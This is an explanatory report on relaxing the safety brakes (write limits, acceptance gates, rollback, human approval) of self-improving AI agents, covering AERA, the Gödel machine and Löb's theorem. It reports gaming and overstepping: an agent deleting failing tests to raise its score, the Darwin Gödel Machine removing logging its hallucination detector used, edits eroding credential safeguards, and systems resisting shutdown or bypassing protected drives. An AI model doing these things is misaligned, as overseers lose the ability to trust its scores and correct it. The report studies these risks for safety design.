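# Can the safety brakes on a bounded self-improving AI agent be relaxed safely?

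## What is a bounded self-improving agent, and what are its brakes?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system changes itself, or builds a successor, in ways that also make it better at making further changes. A bounded self-improving agent does this within stated limits on what it may change, how much and how fast. Its brakes are the mechanisms that enforce those limits by blocking, slowing or reversing the agent's changes to itself, or by requiring approval for them. Brakes block good changes along with bad ones and take up engineers' time, so the people who run such agents have an ongoing reason to loosen them. Whether they can do so safely depends on the brake and on how "safely" is defined.

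The agents in this report are mostly language models with software around them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reserves the word "agent" for a model that works in a loop, in which it reads files and tool results, acts, reads what happened and continues until it meets a stopping condition. The harness is everything around the model that lets it do this, namely the prompts, tools, memory and the code that connects them. All of it is ordinary text and code, so an agent that can edit a program can also edit its own harness.

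### The loop

A proposer, usually the agent itself, suggests a change to the agent. An evaluator, which may be a test suite, a proof checker, another model or a person, scores the changed version. An acceptance gate keeps or discards the change by applying a rule to that score. If the gate keeps the change, the changed agent makes the next proposal. The process is recursive because a better agent should also be better at proposing changes.

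The best-known working example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that would change itself only after proving the change useful. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces the proof with tests. The system starts with one coding agent that has a command line and a file editor. In each round, it picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The resulting agent then attempts a set of coding tasks. It enters the archive if it compiles and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of bug reports from real Python projects, rose from 20% to 50%. The underlying model's weights never changed, and neither did the procedure for choosing parents and keeping the archive,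 which the agent could not edit.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a good deal here depends on the assumption that a higher score on coding tasks means more skill at self-modification. This is plausible for a coding agent, since editing its own code is a coding task. It would be much less plausible for an agent that books travel.

Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, divide the loop slightly differently (diagnose, propose, evaluate, implement) and use the word "recursive" more strictly. In their example, a coding agent keeps submitting patches that it has not tested. It could add a line to its prompt telling it to run the tests first, which changes how it works. It could change the rule that selects its training examples, which changes how it learns. Or it could rewrite the procedure by which it revises such rules, and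 they call only this last change recursive. The task objective, acceptance criteria and resource budget stay fixed in all three cases.

### What the agent changes, and who checks

An agent can change its outputs, its harness, its weights or its evaluator. These changes differ in how long a mistake lasts. A revised answer lasts only until the task ends. Weight updates made while the agent is working last for a session, according to Chen and colleagues, but updates from a training phase persist in the model. Harness changes accumulate indefinitely.

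Chen and colleagues sort systems by what they improve and who validates the improvement. In their scheme, a system can improve its behaviour in deployment (both its outputs and its harness), its policy through training, its evaluator, or the research process itself. A person may review every change, an automatic signal may check changes while people audit the results and control deployment, or the system may validate and apply its changes without human review. Nearly all the work they survey falls in the second of these three groups.

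Changing the evaluator differs in kind from the other changes because it changes what the score measures. If an agent passes 120 of 200 tests and then deletes 50 of the tests it fails, its pass rate rises from 60% to 80%, even though it is no better at anything. Conversely, replacing sloppy tests with demanding ones is useful but can lower the score. The score is evidence about whether a change to the harness helped, but someone outside the loop has to judge whether a new evaluator is a better measure than the old one.

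Chen and colleagues draw this line between bounded self-refinement, where a system improves against a fixed external evaluator, and open-ended self-improvement, where the system also changes the criteria for improvement and has no fixed standard to be measured against. They use "bounded" to describe only the evaluator, not safeguards such as spending caps and rollback. There is also a serious case for letting evaluators change, because a fixed benchmark stops being informative once an agent has outgrown it or learned to game it. Some of the systems in the survey evolve their evaluators alongside their agents for that reason.

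### A coding agent with six brakes

Suppose a software company uses a coding agent to fix bugs. Every night the agent reads the logs of the day's failures and edits its own harness, but the model's weights don't change. The agent works under six brakes.

1. A write perimeter. The agent can change the files in its harness folder and nothing else. This stops it from editing the tests, the logs, the gate or the settings of its own model.
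2. An acceptance gate. Each new version runs against the old one on a batch of bugs, some of which contain a trap, such as another user's password left in a file. The gate stops changes that do visible damage.
3. A capacity limit. The harness may not grow beyond a certain size or number of tools. This stops the agent from becoming so flexible that good test results no longer predict what it does in new cases.
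4. A spending and rate cap. The agent has a nightly budget and may adopt at most five changes a week. This stops a runaway loop, and it keeps changes from arriving faster than people can read them.
5. Rollback. The company stores every version and can restore any of them, which stops a bad change from becoming permanent.
6. Human approval. An engineer signs off on some changes before they take effect. This stops a change that passes every test and that a sensible person would still refuse.

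*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that comes close to this. One agent edits the harness of a coding agent and can write only inside a workspace. The run records, the verifier and the model configuration are read-only, which Lin and colleagues say stops the agent from disabling the verifier, swapping in another model or raising the reasoning budget. Each edit includes a written prediction of which tasks it will fix and which it may break. The next round checks the prediction and reverts edits that did not work. Nobody approved the edits one by one. Ten rounds took about 32 hours and raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, from 69.7% to 77.0%. The predictions were reliable about fixes but, by Lin and colleagues' own account, failed to foresee regressions, which matter more for safety.

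A write perimeter requires someone to decide where the harness ends and the brakes begin. In *HarnessX* (2026), the Darwin Agent Team divides a harness into nine dimensions, including "evaluation and reward" and "control and safety", and the system edited all nine. The perimeter must also be enforced in code. According to *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), safety rules in instruction files are not enforced unless code blocks the forbidden tool calls. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes such code, including a guard that works out where each file path really leads and rejects any outside the project folder, and a permission layer that sorts every action into allow, ask or deny.

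Gates vary a lot in what they require. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) points out that the Darwin Gödel Machine scores its changes but does not require protected cases that passed before a change to pass after it. Agents can still improve under a stricter gate. *Self-Harness* (2026) describes a system that keeps only edits that pass validation, including a regression check, and one model's pass rate rose from 42.2% to 53.9%.

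The capacity limit is the least intuitive brake. Capacity measures how many different behaviours a class of models can fit. The usual measure is the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of cases that the class can sort into "yes" and "no" in every possible way. If the VC dimension is 10, there are ten cases that the class can fit perfectly whatever the answers are, so a perfect fit on those ten is no evidence about an eleventh. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) proves that learning guarantees that hold for any distribution of data survive self-modification if and only if the family of models the agent can reach has a finite VC dimension. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) warns that if the dimension is infinite, a finite number of corrections may no longer generalise. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026)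 argues that fixing the weights is not enough, because an agent that rewrites its tools and code can keep extending what it is able to do.

*Code as Agent Harness* (2026) offers a workable list of what should need human approval: changes to permissions, network access, credentials, deployment and the review rules. The engineer in the example uses that list.

### Invariants

An invariant is a property that must hold before and after every change the agent makes to itself. One invariant is that the agent never logs in with someone else's password. The brakes are the means of keeping invariants true.

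In *Exo*, Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues (2026) build an agent around two invariants. First, new entries can only be added to the end of the record of past actions, and existing entries never change. Second, a new version of the agent's code takes effect only if a separate program, the guardian, approves it; otherwise the old version stays. Almost everything else can be edited, including the agent's strategy for improving itself. Krentsel and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can get worse even while both invariants hold. Their default guardian checks only that the new code builds.

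If a safety rule sits inside a program that the agent can rewrite in full, some sequence of workable edits will change the rule. Moving enforcement into an evaluator inside the same program does not help, because the agent can rewrite the evaluator too. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) derives this as a corollary and concludes that unconditional protection has to come from outside the part of the system the agent can rewrite. The corollary shows that such a sequence of edits exists, but it gives no probability that an agent would ever make those edits.

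Even a well-placed guard can stop working after the agent changes. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot whose updated controller exceeds the assumptions behind its safety guard. Similarly, a guard that blocks the delete command no longer stops the coding agent from deleting files once the agent has written a tool that deletes them another way. So someone has to recheck the invariant after each change, and sometimes the guard as well.

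### Relaxing a brake

Relaxing a brake can mean loosening its threshold, widening what the agent may change, handing a human decision to a machine, or removing the brake.

*Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) measures the effect of loosening a brake's threshold. One of its gates kept a change only if a statistical test showed that the gain was unlikely to be luck. With the test at the usual 5% level, the gate accepted a true gain of 7.5 percentage points in only 8% of decisions. At the 20% level, it accepted the same gain 54% of the time, but it also accepted 17% of the edits that deleted a safeguard while another safeguard hid the loss.

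One way to relax a brake is to widen what the agent may change. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, this would mean letting the agent edit the parent-selection procedure, which Zhang and colleagues leave to future work. Another way is to hand a human decision to a machine. In the company's case, a second model would approve permission changes instead of the engineer. The simplest way is to remove the brake. If the company deletes the nightly budget, the agent runs for as long as it finds something to edit.

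Pu and colleagues want authorisation and a fresh assessment for any of these, and they hold that better task scores alone do not justify relaxing a requirement. That seems right, because a pass rate measures how many bugs the agent fixes and is almost no evidence of what it would do with a stranger's password.

In all these cases people decide, but brakes are also lost without any such decision. For example, So and colleagues recall that the Darwin Gödel Machine made an edit that removed the logging its own hallucination detector relied on (a hallucination is something the model has made up).

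A series of changes that each look reasonable can also weaken a brake. So and colleagues worked with an assistant whose notes held several people's login details, protected by four overlapping written rules. They planted edits that each deleted one rule, to test whether the gate would accept them. In one run, a gate that checked every trap task in its batch for harm accepted three deletions in a row. The final harness misused credentials in 2.5% of runs, below the 5% threshold So and colleagues set for counting it as protected. With a weaker model, the same harness misused them in 57.5% of runs. The margin, the smallest number of further safeguards whose loss would let harm through, had fallen from two to one, but the gate did not measure it. Because the deletions were planted, they show what a gate lets through, not how often an agent would try to delete a rule. When a model was free to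 rewrite the text, it seldom deleted a rule outright and instead trimmed the checks inside it.

### What "safely" could mean

The strictest reading of "safely" is that the agent never adopts an unsafe change. A gate that rejects every change meets this standard, so the standard is only interesting if the gate must also let good changes through. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that, in the fully general case, no gate that always reaches a verdict can be guaranteed to accept every improvement and reject everything else. Explicit limits on the evaluation and on the number of proposals make this guarantee possible, but only for the score that the gate measures, which can rise in every round while the true score falls.

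On a weaker reading, total risk must be bounded. This risk depends on the false acceptance rate, the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe change. If the rate stays at 1% and each decision is independent, the gate has about a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of stopping all of 100 unsafe proposals, and almost no chance of stopping all of 1,000. If the rate instead falls with the square of the number of proposals (1%, then 0.25%, then 0.11% and so on), the total never exceeds about 1.6%, however long the agent runs. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) defines self-improvement as safe when the false acceptance rates add up to a finite number while the expected number of accepted improvements grows without limit. In practice, the bound can be an error budget. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes an admission gate that has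 one, with guarantees that depend on the gate's statistical assumptions.

"Safely" could also mean that any harm can be undone. This definition relies heavily on rollback, which is useless to someone who wants no unsafe change ever, because it acts after the fact. But rollback only restores files. If the coding agent has already sent a customer's password to an outside server, restoring the old harness does not retrieve it. Nor can rollback repair a gripper that a robot broke while practicing, or restore the practice the robot missed as a result. Harm within the software can also be hard to undo. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which a poisoned benchmark led a self-improving system to adopt a standing instruction to skip the security check on web connections. Its successors inherited the instruction and kept writing insecure code even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.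 Going back to a version from before the poisoning might have worked, but somebody would first have had to notice the problem.

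## How did relaxing the brakes become a research question?

The idea of a self-improving machine is decades older than any program that fits it. In the mid-1960s the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines than they can, because design is one of those activities. Its successors could do the same, and Good predicted an "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and its risks, later used the term "seed AI" for the program that would start such a process, which people would write and which would then rewrite itself.

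Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, explains how recursive self-improvement differs from ordinary tuning. An optimiser, a program that makes other programs run faster, might speed up its own code by 20% on the first pass and 3% on the second, and have nothing left to gain after a few more. A recursively self-improving program would have to avoid these diminishing returns by completely replacing its methods several times. Yampolskiy knew of no such program, but he already had questions about its brakes. Must some of the code, such as the goals or the module that verifies changes, stay the same in every generation? Can the process run cut off from the internet and from people? Can someone pause it at any point, for as long as they like? The first question is more pressing because he also thought that a system would probably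 remove its programmers' constraints as it became smarter and more rational.

### A system with built-in limits

By then a European group had built a system with protected code of this kind. In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013) describe AERA (the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture), a design for control software that keeps learning after it leaves the lab. They call its autonomy bounded for three reasons. Its mission includes constraints it must respect. Its designers bar it from rewriting some parts of itself, such as the part that manages its motivations, because it might otherwise get around those constraints. And it never has enough time, memory, computing power or knowledge to do everything it ideally should.

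The ban on rewriting is clearly a brake. Scarce resources are a fact about machines, but they restrain the system too. AERA pursues only its most valuable goals when resources are short and takes up more speculative ones when they are plentiful. An owner who buys a faster computer therefore relaxes a bound, perhaps without realizing it.

AERA starts from a seed, which holds a few commands, some top-level goals called drives, and a handful of models. A model is a small rule that links one event to a later one, such as a command to move the hand and the hand's new position. AERA runs models forwards to make predictions, such as where the hand will be after a command, and backwards to make plans, such as which command will move the hand to a given position.

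AERA starts learning when a prediction fails or a goal succeeds in a way that no model predicted. It searches recent events for a possible cause and writes a new model that links that cause to the outcome. Nivel and colleagues admit that this is closer to guessing than to proving, so a new model starts with low reliability and little influence. It gains influence if its predictions come true, and the system deletes it if they keep failing. AERA also tracks how often each kind of prediction succeeds. When that rate falls far enough below its past best, the system looks for an explanation, giving larger drops higher priority.

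Nivel and colleagues tested a prototype called S1, which watched two people talk through animated figures in a kind of video call and then took the place of either one. In the first experiment, one person told the other to pick up and move coloured cubes and spheres. After watching for about two and a half minutes, or 17 turns of conversation, S1 played both roles without a mistake. In the second experiment, an interviewer asked about recycling various objects on a table. The vocabulary was 100 words, and S1 started with no grammar. After about 20 hours and 8,000 turns, the researchers again found no errors. S1 had also seen an interviewer interrupt when time was running out, and it did the same when a person gave unusually long answers.

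This was a striking result for 2013, but it is weak evidence about safety. S1 watched its own developers, and the experiments measured how well it conducted an interview, not whether it became better at learning. The time limit did test a constraint under pressure, but missing it would also have made S1's goals fail, so S1 had nothing to gain by breaking it. Nivel and colleagues say that claiming bounded self-improvement in general requires evidence that the approach scales, and that it was too early to judge whether it does. S1 also had trouble with hidden causes and could not run experiments to fill gaps in its knowledge.

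AERA can model and control its own operation, but S1 did not use this ability. The ability matters for the brakes because Nivel and colleagues list lowering the priority of some drives as one remedy for an overloaded system, and they allow the system to apply it itself. Since a drive can express a constraint, an overloaded system could in principle give less weight to a constraint that it has no permission to delete.

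### Small changes instead of proofs

Bas Steunebrink, one of AERA's designers, generalized its way of learning into five requirements for any change that a system makes to itself. He set them out in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Steunebrink, 2017), a talk with the same title as the AERA report. The change should be fine-grained, involving only a very small piece of the system. It should be additive, putting the new piece beside the old ones instead of overwriting them. It should be tentative, with little influence at first. The system should rate it over time by its results. It should also be revertible, so that the system can remove it.

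Suppose the software company's coding agent tentatively infers that it should run the tests before submitting a patch. Under these rules, it would add one instruction to do so, follow it on a few bugs, compare results over several weeks, and then either rely on the instruction more or remove it.

Steunebrink wanted these rules to replace the proofs that the Gödel machine requires. Revathi Kumar (2016) sets out his reasons in *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*. A proof holds only for a simplified description of the world. A system that relies on proofs runs into logical obstacles when it reasons about its successors. And finding changes that it can prove useful takes either great foresight from the programmer or an impossibly long search. In *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber (2016) also worry that a system might optimise itself perfectly for a flawed original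 goal. Schmidhuber invented the Gödel machine, so this is partly a criticism of his own design.

The case for small changes is also an early argument for relaxing a brake. AERA has no acceptance gate to check changes in advance, and relies instead on small steps, ratings and reversal. Nivel and colleagues argue that the system may always add a model because a new model has too little influence to change its behaviour much, so the system needs no protection against destructive rewriting.

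That trade is reasonable when mistakes do little harm. If S1 says "thank you" at the wrong moment, it spoils one exchange and the model's rating drops. But ratings and rollback both come after the harm, which is too late if it can't be undone. Small steps can also add up to a large change. So and colleagues planted small edits, and three of them left a harness that would let harm through if it lost one more safeguard. Those edits were deletions. A strictly additive system could not make them, but it could get the same effect by adding an exception to a rule. Nivel and colleagues concede that their system's changes would be useless if its environment were too deceptive or hostile.

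### The deadline for control

In his 2017 list of bounds, Steunebrink kept the AERA report's mission (now called "tasks") and its scarcity of resources and knowledge, but listed ethics in place of the parts that the system may not rewrite. He added that the bounds may be unknown beforehand and may change over time. Programmers can't write a file permission for a limit they don't yet know, so the system would have to learn such limits, and Steunebrink gives its teachers more responsibility than its programmers. The idea resembles Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it. Steunebrink's project was to work out what to teach, in what order, and how to test whether the system had understood, while the stakes were still low.

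He argues that the teaching has to work before the system can stop someone from pressing the off switch, by force or by persuasion. In his view, whoever controls a powerful entity must be at least as powerful as it is. Some AI systems may become much more powerful than people and their tools. People could then no longer control them, so the systems would have to control themselves. Nobody could count on that unless the systems' ethical values had already settled into stable constraints.

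The premise about power is false as a general rule. A spending cap only adds up costs and compares the total with a limit, yet it stops a coding agent of any skill as long as the agent cannot reach the account. Whether a control works depends on whether the agent can get around it. Chen and colleagues describe a line of work whose conclusion is nearly the opposite of Steunebrink's. Its argument is that controls belong outside the agent's running program, because inputs that influence the agent can also reach any control inside that program.

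The premise is more convincing for an agent that can act in many ways. Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber describe a drive that the system cannot delete, but they accept that careful programming cannot stop it from bypassing the drive, for example by operating on its own hardware. The more an agent can do, the more such routes its designers have to close in advance, including persuading a person. The agent needs only one route that they missed, so the deadline could arrive well before it is more powerful than its designers overall.

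If a controller did have to match what it controls, that would also undermine Steunebrink's own solution. A growing system is weaker today than it will be next year, so today's version, which people have taught, could not control next year's. Self-control works only if next year's version still has the same values, and the argument does not show that it will. The argument also leaves out the option of stopping the system's growth before the deadline. Yampolskiy hoped for something similar, a seed AI that improves itself to a certain level and then waits for instructions. But this means keeping a brake in place, and somebody has to know where to set the level.

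A weaker conclusion still holds, which is that if people may lose the ability to correct a system, they should correct it while they can, whatever is true of controllers in general. The hard part is knowing when the system's values have settled. Steunebrink proposes many "pressure tests" over time, but every test before the deadline takes place while the off switch still works, and people need to know how the system behaves when it doesn't. The values that settle may also be the wrong ones. Steunebrink objects that proofs can preserve a flawed goal, but the same objection applies to flawed values that have become permanent.

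### The Asilomar principle

Steunebrink gave his talk on 4 January 2017 at a workshop attached to the Beneficial AI conference in Asilomar, California, where participants were working on a set of principles for AI. Under the first draft of the principle on recursive self-improvement, people should do most of the work of designing AI systems, and any system that modifies algorithms, including its own, should retain "verifiable safety of the full new system". Steunebrink called this approach wrong and unsafe. A revised draft required "strict safety and control measures" for systems whose self-improvement or self-replication could lead to exponential growth in quality or quantity. He thought this still missed the main point, which for him was teaching the AI to recognise when a series of steps would end in a breach of its ethical limits.

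The final wording, in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), is close to the revised draft. It specifies systems that "recursively" self-improve and replaces "exponentially" with "rapidly". At least 90% of the participants supported each principle on the final list, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017).

The first draft was more useful for deciding when a brake can be removed. Its invariant was that the system's safety had to remain verifiable whatever the system changed, so a developer could have argued that a particular brake wasn't needed to keep safety verifiable. The final wording requires control measures without specifying what they have to achieve, so it provides no way to tell whether a particular measure is still necessary.

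### Why the question is still open

AERA's designers did not switch to language models. In *The Holon System*, Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022) call it a misconception that such models have made general intelligence imminent. Most agents in 2026 are nevertheless built on language models, and "bounded" has acquired a third meaning in the literature on these agents. Chen and colleagues use it to mean that the evaluator stays fixed and outside the system, because people could not otherwise check the improvement.

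This sets the evaluator apart from the other bounds. If the software company removes its agent's spending cap and the agent gets worse at fixing bugs, the company will see the decline in its test results. But once it lets the agent rewrite the tests, it can't rely on them to find out whether that was a mistake.

Chen and colleagues report an apparent counterexample. Their system, A-Evolve-Training, ran the later stages of training for a 30-billion-parameter model over several weeks with no person in the loop. Partway through, candidate models were reaching record scores on the system's own development metric without doing any better on an external target. The system detected the mismatch and began to count the misleading scores against a candidate. This is encouraging, but the system could detect it only because it still had an outside measure.

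The guarantees that theorists have proved for self-improving agents rely on bounds such as a finite VC dimension, a limited number of proposals or a fixed score. Some researchers want agents that can improve beyond such bounds. In *The Unavoidable Problem of Self-Improvement in AI* (Creighton, 2019), Ramana Kumar, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, said that allowing only limited, vetted forms of self-improvement would sidestep the core problem. He wanted an agent that could build another agent so capable that people could not reason directly about its safety in advance. The first agent would do part of that reasoning, and people would need to be able to trust it.

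Kumar also doubted that the limited route was any easier. He thought that preventing even one specific kind of modification would require understanding self-improvement so well that the same understanding would probably solve the whole problem. That seems too pessimistic for the company's agent, because a file permission can stop it from editing the tests, and setting one requires no theory of self-improvement. His point is stronger for other ways the agent might inflate its score, which a file permission does not prevent.

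How much a system could gain beyond the bounds is also uncertain. Chen and colleagues judge bounded self-refinement an engineering success, while open-ended self-improvement runs into limits on outside data, computing power and evaluation. None of the impossibility results they review caps what bounded improvement could achieve when people choose its direction. However, they expect a fixed evaluator to eventually hold a system back. Yang, a researcher quoted in Der Spiegel (2026), considers verification the real gap on the way to autonomous systems. If Yang is right, developers have more to gain from improving evaluators than from relaxing the brakes.

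Little of the literature addresses these questions directly. Of the 1,250 papers in the survey by Chen and colleagues, 60, or just under 5%, concern foundations, limits and safety. This share is only a rough guide, because the search terms shaped the sample and some safety work appears under other headings. Chen and colleagues suggest that neither benchmarks nor product plans reward theory and governance research. They identify measurement as the largest gap, having found essentially no technical work on how a developer could show that a training loop is not improving itself past a given threshold.

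## Can an agent prove that its successor will be safe without the brakes?

An agent that could prove its next version safe would need few other brakes. People would not have to approve its changes, limit their number or keep old versions in reserve. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designs an agent whose only brake is proof. It may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites, once it has proved that the rewrite raises its expected utility.

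### The Gödel machine

The machine starts with two programs that run side by side. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that people write in advance. These axioms describe the hardware, the starting code, the costs and rewards, what the designers know about the environment, and the utility function, which is typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The software can contain its own description without circularity, since a program can print its own text.

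The searcher runs short programs that write proofs, and it gives more time to those with a higher starting probability. In phase 10 of the search, a program with a probability of 1/8 gets up to 128 steps, and this limit doubles with each later phase. These programs can change a proof only through six instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference, so they can't insert an invalid step.

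The search succeeds when it reaches a target theorem, which states that switching to a specific new program at a specific moment brings higher utility than leaving the code alone. The machine checks that there is still time, waits for that moment and hands control to the new program, which may overwrite everything except hardware elements such as the clock.

Schmidhuber calls any such rewrite globally optimal because leaving the code alone means continuing to search, so its utility already includes that of any better rewrites the search would find later. If it were worth waiting for one of those, the target theorem would be false, and a machine that proves only true theorems could not prove it. The result is relative to the utility function, the axioms and the original search method. A much better rewrite may exist, but the machine has to ignore it if it can't prove that the rewrite is better.

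Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent. This assumption seems too weak, because consistent axioms can still be false. If the axioms include a closing time of 8.30 for a supermarket that closes at 8, the machine can prove that it should set out for the supermarket at 8.10.

### What people have built

Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber worked towards an implementation in the early 2010s, but recent systems named after it use tests instead of proofs.

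A target theorem would cover the effect of a change on all later changes, but this effect is hard to measure with tests. Wang, Piękos and colleagues find in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's coding score, which the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on, can diverge from the agent's potential to improve itself. They therefore judge an agent by its clade, a biology term for an ancestor and all its descendants.

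A perfect measure of programs would make self-improvement fast, but computing it may take more time than it saves. *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) describes simulations of systems that choose among up to about a million programs. Each program proposes others, and the system switches whenever a proposal has a better rating. The number of steps needed to find the best program grew only with the logarithm of the number of programs. However, the simulation computed all the ratings beforehand, which took longer than examining every program. According to the same paper, the more rigorous alternative is for a program to reason about its own future behaviour, including its rewrites, but how to do this is an open problem.

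### Löb's theorem

A 1955 theorem by the logician Martin Löb is an obstacle to such reasoning. Suppose the software company's coding agent reasons in a formal theory T, which includes ordinary arithmetic. It is considering a successor that also uses T and takes an action only after T proves the action safe. The agent can confirm this rule by reading the successor's code. To approve the successor, it must also prove in T, for every action the successor might take, that if T proves the action safe, then the action is safe. Löb's theorem shows that T can prove this implication only for actions that it already proves safe.

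In the proof, □P means "T proves P". The proof requires that T can check and combine its own proofs, and can prove that it can. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) gives the exact conditions, which logicians call Axiom K, Axiom 4 and the Rule of Necessitation. The proof also needs a sentence that refers to itself, which Kurt Gödel showed how to construct. Let L be "if □L, then P", and assume that T proves "if □P, then P". T then proves P as follows.

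1. Suppose □L. T can check its own proofs, so □□L as well.
2. T therefore proves both L and □L. But L is the sentence "if □L, then P", so T can combine the two into a proof of P. This gives □P.
3. By assumption, if □P, then P. So P.
4. The supposition □L has led to P. In other words, if □L, then P. That is L itself, so T has proved L.
5. Since T has proved L, it can check the proof and conclude □L.
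6. L and □L together give P.

So for every sentence P, if T proves "if □P, then P", it also proves P. When P is "0 = 1", this becomes Gödel's result that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

For the coding agent, let P be "deleting the customer database is safe". P is false, so a reliable T never proves it, and the sentence "if T proves P, then P" is true. But T can't prove that sentence, because it would then also prove P. So the agent can't rule out, by reasoning in T, that its successor will find a proof of P and delete the database. It can approve the successor by this route only if it has already proved that every action the successor might take is safe.

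This defeats the purpose of building a more capable successor, whose actions nobody can list in advance. The difficulty also arises without a new successor, since an agent cannot even affirm that its present reasoning is sound, as the mathematician Nik Weaver points out in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013).

Löb's theorem makes an agent with a proof gate too cautious rather than dangerous, since the agent will turn down good successors. The danger comes from the obvious repair, which is to add to T the axiom "if T proves P, then P" for every P. If T in these axioms means the extended theory, then by Löb's theorem that theory proves everything, including that deleting the database is safe, and the gate will accept any change.

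This mistake is easy to make. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use one of the standard logics of knowledge and belief, and these logics become inconsistent in the same way once they can express sentences that refer to themselves. The paper proposes two logics that avoid the problem. Any such logic must give up at least one of the three conditions or the self-referring sentence, because together they are enough to prove Löb's theorem.

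The Gödel machine faces the same difficulty. Schmidhuber argues that later rewrites won't be destructive because the machine makes its first rewrite only if it can prove that the rewrite is useful for all future ones. He is correct, but the machine may never find such a proof. He suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher. But finding theorems sooner helps only if acting on them helps, and proving that in general seems to require the step that Löb's theorem blocks.

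A rewrite avoids the difficulty most cleanly when the machine stops relying on proofs afterward. Schmidhuber describes a world in which the best strategy is to press a lever forever, and a short proof shows that the machine should start at once. The machine might then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. These environments, which he calls uninteresting, matter for safety because the machine would have removed its only brake after validly proving that it should.

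### Ways around the obstacle

T cannot prove that T is reliable, but a stronger theory can. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff look for designs in which each agent can approve a successor much like itself, so that the generations repeat like tiles on a floor. One approach uses a chain of theories in which T1 is T plus the axiom that whatever T proves is true, T2 adds the same axiom about T1, and so on. An agent that reasons in T100 can approve a successor that reasons in T99, which can approve one that reasons in T98. The chain ends with the hundredth successor, which reasons in T and cannot approve another in this way.

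So every successor reasons in a weaker theory than its parent, and the designers fix the number of generations at the start. This could be tolerable for a bounded agent. If each change used up one theory, a chain of a million would last the company's agent more than 3,800 years at its cap of five changes a week. If plain T is true, every theory in the chain is also true. But the agent could run out of theories much sooner if it also used one up whenever it left a decision to its later self. The agent also could never adopt a theory as strong as its present one, however good the reasons.

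Removing the countdown can cause the opposite failure, which Yudkowsky calls the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point, and it doesn't matter when. It reasons that it can leave the job to its successor, which will either press the button or prove that the next successor will. Every generation reasons the same way, so no agent ever presses it. Anyone who designs agents to trust their successors without limit therefore also has to show that one of them will eventually do the work.

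The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, named the general problem "Vingean reflection", after the novelist Vernor Vinge. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a paper on it by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. The idea is that nobody can predict exactly what a much smarter agent will do without being about as smart, so a parent must reason about its successor in general terms, such as "whatever it does, it will have a good reason", instead of action by action. Fallenstein and Soares explain why that reasoning has to be reliable and study it in simplified formal models, but they do not offer a design for a practical agent.

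Fallenstein later worked with Ramana Kumar on carrying out the missing step inside a real proof checker. *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015) shows how to get from "P is provable" to P, with the reasoning checked by HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic. The method requires an extra assumption, that there exists a kind of infinite set so large that its existence can't be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics. With an endless series of such assumptions, the paper extends the method to systems that replace themselves. This makes the trust explicit and checkable, but it still comes from an assumption that people add from outside. The result also concerns logic alone, so an agent would need a separate description of the world it acts in.

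Another response is to give up certainty. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. It is designed so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits against those probabilities while risking a limited sum. This condition gives the algorithm a form of self-trust. Roughly, on the assumption that it will later give a statement a probability above 90%, it already gives the statement about that probability. This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because "probably true" is a weaker claim than "true".

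This self-trust leaves out much of what the company needs to know about its agent. It is guaranteed only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes. It covers beliefs about statements, so it does not show that an action is safe. It also applies to a later self that runs the same algorithm, while the difficulty with a self-improving agent is that its later self may run a different one. The algorithm that has this self-trust is far too slow for practical use.

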